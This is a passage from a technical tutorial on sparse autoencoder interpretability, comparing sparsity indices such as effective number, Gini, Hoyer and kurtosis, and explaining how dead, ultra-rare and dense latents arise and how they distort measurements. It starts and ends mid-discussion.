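It is therefore the effective number expressed as a fraction of the list's length. It ranges from $1/n$, when one entry has all the activity, to 1, when all entries are equal. The name is unfortunate, because a high "sparseness" means a dense code. William Vinje and Jack Gallant's version reverses the scale and stretches it to run from 0 to 1:

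$$S_{VG}=\frac{1-a}{1-1/n}=1-\frac{N_{\text{eff}}-1}{n-1}$$

The Hoyer measure compares the sum of the entries with the square root of the sum of their squares. It too runs from 0 to 1:

$$S_H=\frac{\sqrt n-\dfrac{\sum_i r_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}}}{\sqrt n-1}=\frac{\sqrt n-\sqrt{N_{\text{eff}}}}{\sqrt n-1}$$

For the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, sort the entries from smallest to largest, $r_{(1)}\le\dots\le r_{(n)}$:

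$$G=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{r_{(k)}}{\sum_i r_i}\left(\frac{n-k+\frac12}{n}\right)$$

The Gini index equals the average absolute difference between two entries divided by twice the mean. It is 0 when all entries are equal and $1-1/n$ when only one of the $n$ entries is non-zero.

Excess kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from rare values far from the mean. A normal distribution scores 0:

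$$K=\frac{\frac1n\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)^4}{\left(\frac1n\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)^2\right)^2}-3$$

The Treves-Rolls, Vinje-Gallant and Hoyer formulas can all be written in terms of $N_{\text{eff}}$, and they contain the same information once $n$ is fixed. They rank the tokens of one dictionary identically, so the choice between them affects only scale and readability. The Gini index can disagree with them. For example, the token with activations 10 and nine 1s is sparser by effective number than a token with five equally active latents (3.3 against 5), but less sparse by Gini in a dictionary of any width, because Gini gives more weight to the nine weak latents. In a dictionary of ten latents, the Gini values would be 0.43 and 0.50.

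### Rows and columns

Any of these indices measures population sparseness when computed on a row of the activation matrix, where $n$ is the number of latents, and lifetime sparseness when computed on a column, where $n$ is the number of tokens. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011), in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, used the same equations in both directions on a matrix of 674 neurons and 806 images. Reilly, Goodwin and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis*, used the Vinje-Gallant index in both directions for neurons in the mouse auditory cortex, and *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* did the same for units in an artificial network.

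Computing the index per token and per latent can give opposite results. In matrix B from the previous section, where one latent fires on all eight tokens, every token's row has a Vinje-Gallant index of 1, the sparsest possible value, while the active latent's column has an index of 0. In matrix C, where one token activates all eight latents, that token scores 0 and every latent scores 1. The index is undefined for B's seven silent latents and C's seven empty tokens, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Software often turns such cases into 0 or drops them without a warning, so it is best to count them separately.

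Gini and Hoyer averages over rows and columns don't have to match either. Mean L0 equals the sum of the densities because counting is linear, but *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) notes that average population and lifetime values need not agree for measures that are not linear in the distribution of activity. So there is no equivalent of the L0 identity for checking code that computes a Gini or Hoyer average.

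Differences in overall strength between units can also distort population indices. Lehky and colleagues give the example of 99 neurons that fire at 10 spikes per second to every image and one that fires at 100 to every image. The population would appear sparse (its excess kurtosis is about 95), although its response carries no information about which image was shown. The same can happen in SAEs. If fifty latents are active on a token, each with an activation of 1, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 50. Adding a latent that fires at 30 on every token raises L0 to 51 but lowers $N_{\text{eff}}$ to $80^2/950\approx6.7$.

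Lehky and colleagues control for this by dividing each neuron's responses by its mean response over all images, which lowered their median Vinje-Gallant population index from 0.56 to 0.36. The same procedure would work badly for an SAE, because rare latents have tiny means. A latent that fires at strength 1 on one token in 100,000 has a mean activation of 0.00001, so its normalised activation would be 100,000 and would dominate the index for that token. Dividing by each latent's mean over only the tokens where it is active avoids this. Computing $N_{\text{eff}}$ with and without the dense latents is a cruder check but easier to explain.

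### Hurley and Rickard's six criteria

With so many formulas available, it would help to have some principle for choosing between them. Hurley and Rickard propose six, four of which come from the economist Hugh Dalton's work on inequality of wealth. In plain words:

- Robin Hood: taking from a larger entry and giving to a smaller one, without reversing their order, lowers sparsity.
- Scaling: multiplying every entry by the same positive number changes nothing.
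- Rising Tide: adding the same amount to every entry lowers sparsity, unless all entries were equal to begin with.
- Cloning: joining the list to an exact copy of itself changes nothing.
- Bill Gates: once one entry is large enough, making it larger still raises sparsity.
- Babies: adding entries of zero raises sparsity.

The table applies each change to the list 0, 1, 3, 5. A higher Gini or Hoyer value means a sparser list, while a higher L0 or effective number means a less sparse one.

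| Change | Resulting list | L0 | $N_{\text{eff}}$ | Gini | Hoyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Robin Hood | 0, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 2.8 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Scaling | 0, 2, 6, 10 | 3 | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Rising Tide | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 3.0 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Cloning | 0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 6 | 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Bill Gates | 0, 1, 3, 20 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
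| Babies | 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 2.3 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

Hurley and Rickard compare fifteen sparsity measures against six criteria and recommend the Gini index because it is the only one that meets all six. The Hoyer measure comes second, failing only Cloning, a criterion they admit is arguable for some applications.

The result is correct for the fifteen measures tested, but Treves-Rolls sparseness, $a$, was not among them, and $1-a$ also meets all six criteria. We can write $a=1/(1+c^2)$, where $c$ is the standard deviation divided by the mean. A Robin Hood transfer lowers only the standard deviation and adding a constant raises only the mean, so both reduce $c$ and therefore $1-a$. Scaling and cloning leave $c$ unchanged. Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure meeting Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning must also meet the other two criteria, Bill Gates and Babies.

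Whether the Gini index satisfies Cloning depends on the exact formula. *Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy* (Pastor, Mora-Jiménez and colleagues, 2015) multiplies the formula above by $n/(n+1)$ and finds that this version fails Cloning. For a dictionary with 16,384 latents, the two versions differ by less than one part in 16,000, so the difference is negligible when measuring an SAE.

The original table also seems to contain a mistake. It lists the ratio $\sqrt{\sum r_i^2}/\sum r_i$, which is $1/\sqrt{N_{\text{eff}}}$, as failing Rising Tide. But adding 0.5 to each entry of the list 1, 3, 5 lowers the ratio from 0.657 to 0.637, as the criterion requires, and the argument about $c$ shows that the ratio falls for every list with unequal entries. The effective number therefore fails only Cloning and Babies.

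### Dead and duplicate latents

For a feature dictionary, failing those two criteria is an advantage. To start with Babies, suppose a dictionary has 16,384 latents, 50 of which are equally active on each token, and somebody adds another 16,384 that never fire. The reconstruction doesn't change, and a reader still has the same 50 latents to look at. L0 and $N_{\text{eff}}$ both stay at 50, but the Gini index rises from 0.9969 to 0.9985 and the Hoyer measure from 0.952 to 0.966. Without the dead latents, L0 would have to fall from 50 to about 28 to raise the Hoyer measure that much.

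A training run in which half the latents die can therefore appear to have produced a sparser code. Computing the indices only over latents that fired in the sample removes this bias, but the result then depends on the sample.

The number of units matters in published comparisons too. *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (2025) varied the number of units in a learned code from 2 to 2,048 and found that larger codes were sparser, both by the share of units above a threshold and by a rescaled Treves-Rolls index over images. Extra units that never responded would have been enough to produce the first result. The second is better evidence because each list of activations used to compute the index has one entry per image, so its length did not depend on the number of units.

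Cloning causes the opposite problem. Replacing every latent with two identical copies, each with half the original activation, leaves the reconstruction unchanged but doubles L0 and the effective number from 50 to 100. This doubling is appropriate because a reader now has twice as many latents to inspect, half of them redundant. The Gini index stays at 0.997. The Hoyer measure formally fails the criterion, but it moves only from 0.952 to 0.950, so in practice it is no better than the Gini index at revealing the duplicates.

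Exact duplication of a whole dictionary is artificial, but partial redundancy is common. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that 71% of the 100 top-ranked latents in standard ReLU dictionaries belong to at least one redundant pair, compared with 21% in TopK dictionaries and under 4% in Matryoshka dictionaries.

Hurley and Rickard defend Cloning on the grounds that a measure of sparsity should settle on a value as one draws more numbers from the same distribution. This argument works well for columns, because the tokens are a sample of text and a latent's lifetime sparseness should not double just because the researcher ran twice as many tokens. It is weak for rows, since the latents are the whole dictionary rather than a sample from a larger one. The natural choice is therefore $N_{\text{eff}}$ for rows and $a$, the same quantity divided by the number of tokens, for columns.

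### Crowding near the maximum

The normalised indices also have very little room to vary on SAE activations. With 16,384 latents and equal activations:

| Active latents | $N_{\text{eff}}$ | Gini | Vinje-Gallant | Hoyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.952 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.929 |

Doubling the number of active latents changes the Gini index by 0.003. Unequal activations hardly help. If $k$ of the $n$ latents are active and $G_{\text{act}}$ is the Gini index of those $k$ activations alone, the index for the whole row is

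$$G=1-\frac kn\left(1-G_{\text{act}}\right)$$

With $k=50$ and $n=16{,}384$, $G$ must lie between 0.9969 and 0.9999, whatever the strengths are. Anyone who wants the Gini index to show differences in strength should report $G_{\text{act}}$, which can vary from 0 to 0.98 in this example. (A contrast index that Lehky and colleagues tried, the difference between the largest and smallest response divided by their sum, was worse still. It came out close to 1 for every neuron and every image, and it would be exactly 1 for any SAE row with at least one active and one inactive latent.)

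The formula also shows that $G$ depends on the fraction of latents that are active. A dictionary of 65,536 latents with 200 equally active has the same Gini index as one of 16,384 latents with 50 equally active, even though the reader has four times as many latents to check on each token. The Gini index is therefore misleading for comparing dictionaries of different widths.

These indices work better on a model's raw activation vectors. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) computes both the Hoyer and Gini measures on the last hidden state of language models, and *Route-Induced Density and Stability (RIDE)* (2026) averages Hoyer scores over tokens and layers. Raw vectors contain hardly any exact zeros, so L0 would nearly equal the dimension. Their Hoyer and Gini scores are also far from the top of the scale. By calculation, the absolute values of 4,096 independent draws from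 a normal distribution have a Hoyer score of about 0.20 and a Gini index of about 0.41. Comparing an SAE row's score of 0.95 with a raw vector's score of 0.25 is pointless because the two are constructed so differently.

*A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes the Gini index in the SAE's training objective, but applies it to a representation's responses to different transformations rather than to a row or column. A low value means that the responses are balanced. The paper warns that the index measures concentration and not magnitude, so a representation can have a perfectly low score while responding weakly to everything. For this reason, it also reports response strength. The same limitation applies to every index in this section that is unchanged by scaling, including the effective number. For example, a token with ten activations of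 0.001 gets the same value as a token with ten activations of 10.

### Kurtosis mostly restates rarity

Kurtosis has a long history as a measure of sparseness in neuroscience, and *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* still uses it. Foldiak and Endres wrote in 2008 that people had studied it only for model neurons whose responses can be negative, and that it was unclear whether it makes sense for non-negative responses. SAE activations are never negative, so this doubt applies to them.

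The simplest case shows what goes wrong. Suppose that a latent fires with a fixed strength $s$ on a fraction $p$ of tokens and is zero otherwise. Its mean activation is $ps$, so it lies $(1-p)s$ above the mean when active and $ps$ below it when inactive. The variance is $p(1-p)s^2$, and the fourth power of the distance from the mean averages

$$p(1-p)^4s^4+(1-p)p^4s^4=p(1-p)\left[1-3p(1-p)\right]s^4$$

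Dividing by the squared variance and subtracting 3 gives

$$K=\frac{1-6p(1-p)}{p(1-p)}$$

The activation strength cancels, so the excess kurtosis depends only on the density $p$. It is about 5 at $p=0.1$, 95 at $p=0.01$, and 995 at $p=0.001$. For rare latents it is close to $1/p-5$, so a histogram of lifetime kurtosis is roughly a reversed histogram of density.

Real latents vary in activation strength, which affects kurtosis. If the active values followed an exponential distribution, kurtosis at $p=0.01$ would be about 600 instead of 95. But this sixfold increase is small compared with the differences in density within one dictionary, which can easily reach a factor of 10,000.

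The formula also gives the same value for $p$ and $1-p$. A latent that fires at constant strength on 99% of tokens has an excess kurtosis of 95, the same as one that fires on 1%. Selecting latents with high lifetime kurtosis could therefore pick out some of the densest latents in the dictionary along with the rarest. Kurtosis is undefined for dead latents and for latents that fire with exactly the same strength on every token, because their variance is zero.

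Small samples tend to miss rare strong responses and so underestimate selectivity, as Lehky and colleagues explain. A latent that fires once in a sample of $T$ tokens has a kurtosis of about $T-5$, which reflects the sample size more than the latent.

Anyone reporting kurtosis also needs to give the formula, because the name is used for several. Hurley and Rickard use $\sum r_i^4/(\sum r_i^2)^2$, without subtracting the mean, and Pastor and colleagues multiply this by $n$. For a row with 50 equally active latents out of 16,384, these formulas give 0.02 and 328, while excess kurtosis is 323. Hurley and Rickard found that on lists of zeros and ones their version hardly changes until the list is very sparse. This is expected, since its value for $k$ ones is $1/k$. The reciprocal of their version is an effective number based on squared activations, which gives even more weight to the strongest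 latent. For the activations 10 and nine 1s it is 1.2, because the strongest latent has 53% of the total activation but 92% of the total squared activation.

Lifetime Treves-Rolls sparseness separates rarity from strength more cleanly. For the on/off latent, $a$ is equal to the density $p$. For any other latent it is the density multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, which is the Treves-Rolls value over the active tokens alone:

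$$a=\rho\cdot\frac{(\text{mean of the active values})^2}{\text{mean square of the active values}}$$

The factor is 1 if the latent always fires with the same strength and 0.5 if its active values are exponentially distributed, the same benchmark that Foldiak and Endres give for neurons. If a latent has a density of 2% and usually fires at 0.1 but reaches 5 on one in fifty of its active tokens, the factor is about 0.08 and $a$ is only 0.15%. Most of the tokens that activate this latent each add very little to its total activity, so someone reading a random sample of them could easily misjudge what the latent responds to strongly.

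### Which index to use

For most work on SAEs, L0 and the effective number are enough for measuring rows, and density and $a$ are enough for measuring columns, with the column values plotted on logarithmic axes. The Gini and Hoyer measures are reasonable for comparing codes that have the same width and similar numbers of dead latents.

| Question | Index | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| How many latents are active on this token? | L0 | Gives weak and strong activations equal weight |
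| In how many latents is the token's activity concentrated? | Effective number $N_{\text{eff}}$ | One latent that is always strong lowers it on every token; undefined if no latent fires |
| How even are the active latents on this token? | $N_{\text{eff}}$ divided by L0, or the Gini index of the active latents | Uninformative when L0 is close to 1 |
| What share of the dictionary is inactive? | Activity sparseness | Dead latents raise it; depends on the activity cutoff |
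| Which of two codes of equal width is more concentrated? | Hoyer or Gini | Crowd near 1; dead latents raise both, and duplicate latents hardly change either |
| How rarely does this latent fire? | Density | Doesn't depend on strength |
| On how small a share of tokens is its activity concentrated? | Lifetime Treves-Rolls sparseness $a$ | Combines rarity with variation in strength; undefined for a dead latent |
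| Does it have occasional extreme activations? | Kurtosis of its active values only | Needs many firings; over all tokens it mostly restates density |

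## Finding latents that never or hardly ever fire

Lifetime sparseness is undefined for a latent that never fires, and such latents can make up most of a dictionary. When Gao and colleagues took no steps to prevent this, up to 90% of their latents stopped firing. Some latents that seem dead just fire rarely, so a count of dead latents means little unless the sample length is also reported.

### How long the silence has to last

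A latent is called "dead" if it never fires within a given window of tokens. Gao and colleagues use a window of ten million tokens. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) uses about 4.1 million, and *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) uses only 100,000 held-out inputs.

If a latent has density $\rho$ and fires independently on each token, it stays silent for $N$ tokens with probability

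$$(1-\rho)^N\approx e^{-\rho N}$$

A latent that fires on one token in ten million therefore has a 37% chance ($e^{-1}$) of staying silent for ten million tokens. Setting the probability to 5% and solving for $\rho$ gives the highest density that is still plausible after $N$ silent tokens:

$$\rho_{\max}=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{N}\approx\frac3N$$

If a latent never fires in a sample of ten million tokens, we can be 95% confident that its density is below three in ten million. With a sample of 100,000 tokens, the upper bound rises to three in 100,000.

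Wider dictionaries need longer windows. The SAEs that Simon and colleagues train on real models have 8,192 latents and $k=64$, for an average density of 0.78%. A latent that fires a hundredth as often would still fire about eight times in 100,000 inputs. In a dictionary with 16 million latents and an L0 of 100, the average density is about six in a million. If every latent had exactly this density, 54% of them would not fire in a window of 100,000 tokens and would be wrongly labeled dead.

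Tokens from the same document are not independent, which weakens the bound. Suppose the ten million tokens come from 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and a latent for chess notation fires on 20 tokens of every document about chess. The sample then gives 10,000 chances to see the latent fire rather than ten million. If it never fires, we can infer that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 documents activate it, but its density could still be as high as $0.0003\times20/1{,}000$, or six in a million. This is twenty times the earlier limit because the latent fires 20 times in each document that activates it.

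MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) provide a more extreme case in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*. They train SAEs on DeepMind's GraphCast and count a latent as dead if it doesn't fire for five million activation vectors. GraphCast produces 40,962 of these vectors per layer for each global snapshot, and the snapshots are six hours apart, so five million vectors cover only about a month of weather. If the data arrived in chronological order, a latent for a winter phenomenon could count as dead every summer.

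### Dead, rare or specialised

The simplest way to test for a rare latent is to use a longer sample. A latent with a density of one in ten million should fire about ten times in 100 million tokens. If firings are independent, the chance that it never fires in that sample is less than one in 20,000.

A longer sample of the same text won't help if the latent responds to something that text doesn't contain. The researcher then needs a different corpus, such as code, chat transcripts or other languages. The SAE's own training data is the best place to start, because the latent can only have learned from that data. A few firings on unfamiliar text don't prove that a latent is useful, since unusual activation vectors can also activate a latent that has learned nothing, so it helps to read the tokens on which it fires.

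The encoder weights can show that a latent cannot fire on input vectors up to a given length, without waiting to see whether it fires. In a basic encoder, the score of latent $i$ on input vector $x$ is $w_i\cdot x+b_i$, which is at most $\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert+b_i$. If this limit is below the latent's activation threshold for the longest vector in the sample, no vector of that length or shorter can activate the latent. Few latents will be ruled out this way, because the limit allows for inputs that the language model never produces.

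A more practical check is how close the latent came to firing. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, defines a latent's margin as the distance between its score and the point at which it would become active or inactive. For an inactive latent in a TopK SAE, this is its score minus the larger of zero and the $k$-th largest score on that token. Li uses margins to predict how an intervention changes the set of active latents, but they can also help distinguish rare latents from dead ones. Suppose a latent never fired and its margins have a standard deviation of 1. If its highest margin is −0.1, it is probably rare, but if its highest margin is −20, it is almost certainly dead for any similar text.

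### Why latents die

An inactive latent adds nothing to the reconstruction, and a tiny change to its encoder weights would leave it inactive. The gradient of the loss on that token with respect to the latent's weights is therefore zero. If the latent is inactive on every token, its weights don't change. It can fire again only if something else changes, such as a bias that all latents share or the scores of competing latents.

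A strong sparsity penalty can push latents into this state during training. Simon and colleagues started a ReLU SAE with no dead latents, and about 80% died at the highest L1 coefficient they tried. Adam, the usual optimiser, can also contribute because it keeps running averages of past gradients, which go stale while a latent is inactive. When the latent next fires, the stale averages can produce an oversized update that makes it inactive again.

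### Latents that are dead before training starts

Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on language, vision, protein and genomic models, and found that in some models most latents are dead at initialisation. With identical settings, almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. This is because AlphaFold3's activation vectors have a few dimensions with large values that hardly change from input to input, while GPT-2's have no dimension that dominates in this way.

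Let $\mu$ be the mean activation vector and $\sigma$ the vector of each dimension's standard deviation. At initialisation the biases are zero, so a latent's score splits into a constant shift and a signal that depends on the input:

$$w_i\cdot x=\underbrace{w_i\cdot\mu}_{\text{shift}}+\underbrace{w_i\cdot(x-\mu)}_{\text{signal}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

The ratio $\gamma$ measures how much the shifts dominate. Suppose one dimension is always near 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of −0.01 on the large dimension has a shift of −10, and its signal is too small to bring its score above zero. Simon and colleagues call this death by ReLU. With a weight of +0.01, the latent always scores above zero, but a TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ highest scores. If $k$ other latents have much larger shifts, the SAE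 selects them on every input, and the latent is dead by TopK.

The share of dead latents at initialisation follows from $\gamma$ in a few steps. The initial encoder rows are random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, so the shifts are approximately normal across latents, with standard deviation $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt d$. Each latent's signal has a typical standard deviation of $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt d$. Over $N$ inputs, the largest signal is about $C=\Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$ standard deviations, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $N=100{,}000$, $C$ is 4.26. A latent never scores above zero if its shift is below $-C\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt d$, and dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts removes $d$:

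$$P(\text{never above zero})\approx\Phi\!\left(-\frac C\gamma\right)$$

In a TopK SAE with $M$ latents and a high $\gamma$, the cutoff is nearly the same on every input. It lies $t_k=\Phi^{-1}(1-k/M)$ standard deviations up the distribution of shifts, which gives

$$P(\text{never in the top }k)\approx\Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac C\gamma\right)$$

As $\gamma$ grows, the first probability approaches 50% and the second approaches $1-k/M$, or 99.2% for these SAEs. At $\gamma=15$, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, the formulas give 39% and 98%. Simon and colleagues found about 98% of latents dead at initialisation, in line with the second formula. Using ten million inputs instead of 100,000 lowers the second prediction only from 98.4% to 98.1%, so very few of the latents that never fire in 100,000 inputs would turn out to be rare rather than dead.

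Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with death by ReLU and 0.89 with death by TopK. This is strong evidence for the explanation because the formulas have no fitted parameters. However, they overestimate death when activations have heavy tails. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, the largest signal was typically 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3, enough to activate some latents predicted to be dead. Vectors also need to be rescaled to a common length before computing $\gamma$. Without this step, the correlation within the vision model DINOv3-7B was negative.

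### How they come back

Many SAEs subtract a learned bias vector from the input before encoding and add it back after decoding. If this bias comes to equal $\mu$, the shifts disappear. Simon and colleagues tracked the process on artificial activations, where they could set $\gamma$ directly.

At $\gamma=20$, latents that were dead by TopK revived within about 200,000 training steps. The active latents learned to reconstruct the mean, their activations then fell, and the cutoff fell with them. Latents that were dead by ReLU needed the bias to change before they could revive, and none revived when Simon and colleagues froze it. The bias changed slowly. After two million steps it had covered about 90% of $\mu$ at $\gamma=20$, but only 50–70% at $\gamma\ge30$, where 75–90% of latents were still dead. The falling cutoff also caused some latents to die, because active latents near zero dropped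 below it. These deaths offset half of the revivals at $\gamma=20$ and nearly all of them at $\gamma\ge30$.

The ratio $\gamma$ determines how many latents start dead, but the length of $\mu$ affects how long recovery takes. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 have similar values of $\gamma$, and both start with about 98% of latents dead, but AlphaFold3's mean vector is 160 times as long. After equal training, the dead share was 83% on ESM3 and still 98% on AlphaFold3. (That is worse than the 72% in the headline comparison, so training settings matter as well.)

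Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead latents on every language model in their main comparison. But those models were small, and their dictionaries of 8,192 latents were narrow by current standards, so activation outliers may not be the main cause of dead latents in much wider dictionaries.

### Resampling, auxiliary losses and centring

Early remedies tried to repair dead latents during training. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new weights that point towards inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. This moves latents out of the histogram's bar at zero but doesn't guarantee that they become useful. In their main dictionary, 4% of latents were still dead and another 7% had ultra-low densities.

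Gao and colleagues used two other methods. They initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent starts out responding to its own direction, and they added an auxiliary loss. On each input, this loss trains the highest-scoring dead latents to reconstruct the part of the activation vector that the SAE missed. Only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent dictionary were dead. They compare this with an Anthropic dictionary in which 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

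Reviving latents also changes the rest of the density histogram. In a TopK dictionary the densities always add up to $k$, so doubling the number of alive latents halves their average density and moves the main body of the histogram to the left.

The auxiliary loss that Simon and colleagues tested applies ReLU to the dead latents' scores, so a latent that never scores above zero still gets no gradient. The loss helped at moderate $\gamma$ mainly by keeping borderline latents' scores from dropping below zero, and it didn't make the bias learn faster. Yin and colleagues use a linear version, which can also pass a gradient to latents with negative scores.

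Mean-centring removes the shift in the activations from the start by initialising the bias at their centre. On AlphaFold3, this cut the share of dead latents at initialisation from 98% to under 5%. It affects both ends of the density histogram, because a strong shift leaves some latents always on and many always off, while without one, whether most latents fire depends on the input. The latents that remained alive were also more useful. On ESM3, a centred dictionary of 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one of 8,192 captured 73.

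The choice of centre can greatly affect how many latents are dead at initialisation, because a few tokens with extreme activations can pull the ordinary mean far from the typical vector. In one layer of ModernBERT-Large, a language model, 34.5% of latents were dead at initialisation without centring and 88.3% with the ordinary mean. None were dead with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. Centring also fails when nearly all the variation lies in a few directions. In the genomic model Evo1, four of 4,096 directions hold 99% of the variance, and 73% of latents stayed dead at initialisation until Simon and colleagues rescaled all directions to equal variance.

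Good training settings can make methods for reviving dead latents unnecessary. In an April 2024 update on its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic reported that it had stopped resampling because fewer than 1% of its latents were dead at the end of training. Its recipe raises the sparsity penalty gradually over the first 5% of training. In 2026, a sensible default is to initialise the bias at the geometric median, keep an auxiliary loss, and count dead latents throughout training. Some people who train dictionaries report success with other optimisers, or with a high $k$ that they gradually lower. However, Simon and colleagues warn that lowering $k$ can kill latents.

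### The ultra-low-density cluster

The density histograms of early dictionaries often had two humps, one of which was a separate group of latents with very low densities. Bricken and colleagues found almost none of the latents in this group interpretable. In an open-source replication, about 60% of latents had densities below one in 10,000, and their encoder directions were nearly identical. On one input, 95% of them fired together. Latents with nearly the same direction can't represent thousands of different rare properties, so this group was an artefact of training.

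Anthropic explained the shared direction in a February 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread. Its SAEs subtracted a bias from the activations of a layer's neurons before encoding them. For weakly active neurons, this left a nearly constant non-zero input. Weights of the opposite sign to that constant act like a negative bias. Whenever training pushed a latent's activation down, it therefore lowered the latent's real bias and also increased the magnitude of these weights. This moved all such latents in the same direction.

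This also suggests why the latents still fire occasionally. A latent's weights change only when it fires, so they change more slowly as it fires less often. With more training, many of these latents would probably have stopped firing entirely.

A wide dictionary should contain latents for rare things, so low density alone is not a reason to discard a latent. The warning signs are a separate hump in the density histogram, nearly identical encoder directions, and many rare latents firing on the same few tokens.

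### Wide dictionaries with a high L0

Yin and colleagues replace an SAE's fixed nonlinearity with a trainable one. For comparison, they measured the alive fraction of many released dictionaries, the share of latents that fire at least once in 4.1 million tokens. The table gives their percentages for Pythia-160M.

| Approximate L0 | JumpReLU, 4,096 latents | JumpReLU, 16,384 | JumpReLU, 65,536 | TopK, 4,096 latents | TopK, 16,384 | TopK, 65,536 |
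|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 62.2 | 40.9 | 22.0 | 99.8 | 98.6 | 90.3 |
| 80 | 87.9 | 51.3 | 24.2 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 79.6 |
| 320 | 63.7 | 26.1 | 8.7 | 66.3 | 46.3 | 25.5 |
| 640 | 25.6 | 7.0 | 1.7 | 23.3 | 6.8 | 2.6 |

The bottom row works out to about 1,050, 1,150 and 1,110 alive latents for the three JumpReLU dictionaries, so making the dictionary sixteen times wider added almost no alive latents. On average, each alive latent fires on more than half of all tokens. These dictionaries are close to the trivial dictionary with two latents per axis, which for Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions would have 1,536 latents, about half of them active on each token.

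An L0 of 640 is much less extreme for Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions. At that L0, its widest dictionaries still have 58% (JumpReLU) and 71% (TopK) of their latents alive. ReLU dictionaries on Pythia have between 67% and 76% of their latents alive at every L0 that Yin and colleagues measured.

Further training can sometimes revive dead latents. When Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the 4,096-latent TopK dictionary at an L0 of 640 with their new nonlinearity and an auxiliary loss, its alive fraction rose from 23% to 100%. The same fine-tuning raised the alive fraction of the 65,536-latent dictionary only from 2.6% to 3.1%.

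Dead latents can also be a problem when L0 is low. On GraphCast, MacMillan and Ouellette varied $k$ from 16 to 256 and found that dead latents took longest to revive in the sparsest dictionaries, especially wide ones, and in some they never revived. Knowing a dictionary's width and L0 therefore doesn't replace counting its dead latents.

### What dead latents do to other measurements

A dictionary's nominal width overstates its capacity when many latents are dead. Two dictionaries of 65,536 latents, one 90% alive and the other 2% alive, differ more in capacity than two fully alive dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536. Comparisons across widths should therefore give the number of alive latents and the window over which they were counted. Dividing mean L0 by the full width to get average density understates how often the alive latents fire. Dead latents also raise the Gini and Hoyer indices, as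 the previous section showed.

Average interpretability scores can hide latents that never fire. These latents have no activations to explain, so scoring software may omit them without warning. The average then covers only the remaining latents, and a dictionary could score well even if most of its latents never fire.

Dead latents can even improve a benchmark result. The first version of *SAEBench* found less absorption in ReLU SAEs than in newer designs. (In the earlier example, the latent for "short" absorbed part of the latent for words starting with S.) In March 2025 the developers published a correction. After they improved their training method, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of all. They now believe the earlier result came from a high share of dead latents, which is plausible because a dead latent can't absorb anything. But the new training method may have changed more than the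 number of dead latents, so a cleaner test would compare absorption between dictionaries with equal numbers of alive latents.

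## Deciding whether latents that fire very often are errors or real features

The latents at the other end of the density histogram fire on a large share of all tokens. There are usually few of these dense latents. In dictionaries of 131,072 latents, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06%, or at most 78, fired on more than 10% of tokens. But even a few can account for a large share of mean L0, and people often can't tell what dense latents respond to by reading the tokens they fire on.

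Researchers disagree about whether to remove dense latents, which fire very often. Some treat them as artefacts of training that a better loss would remove, while others think that many of them reflect signals the language model carries on nearly every token. Each view is right about some latents. For example, the always-on latents that mean-centring removes are clearly artefacts. The dispute is about the dense latents that remain in well-trained dictionaries.

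### Penalising density

*Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a 2025 research note by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, starts from the fact that mean L0 is the sum of the latents' densities. An L0 penalty is therefore the same for one latent with a density of 0.5 as for 500 latents with a density of 0.001 each. It doesn't specifically discourage dense latents, so they remain whenever they improve reconstruction enough to offset the penalty.

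Their remedy adds a term that grows with the square of each density. If $\hat\rho_i$ is the share of tokens in a training batch on which latent $i$ fires, the penalty has the form

$$S=\sum_i\hat\rho_i\left(1+\frac{\hat\rho_i}{\rho_0}\right)$$

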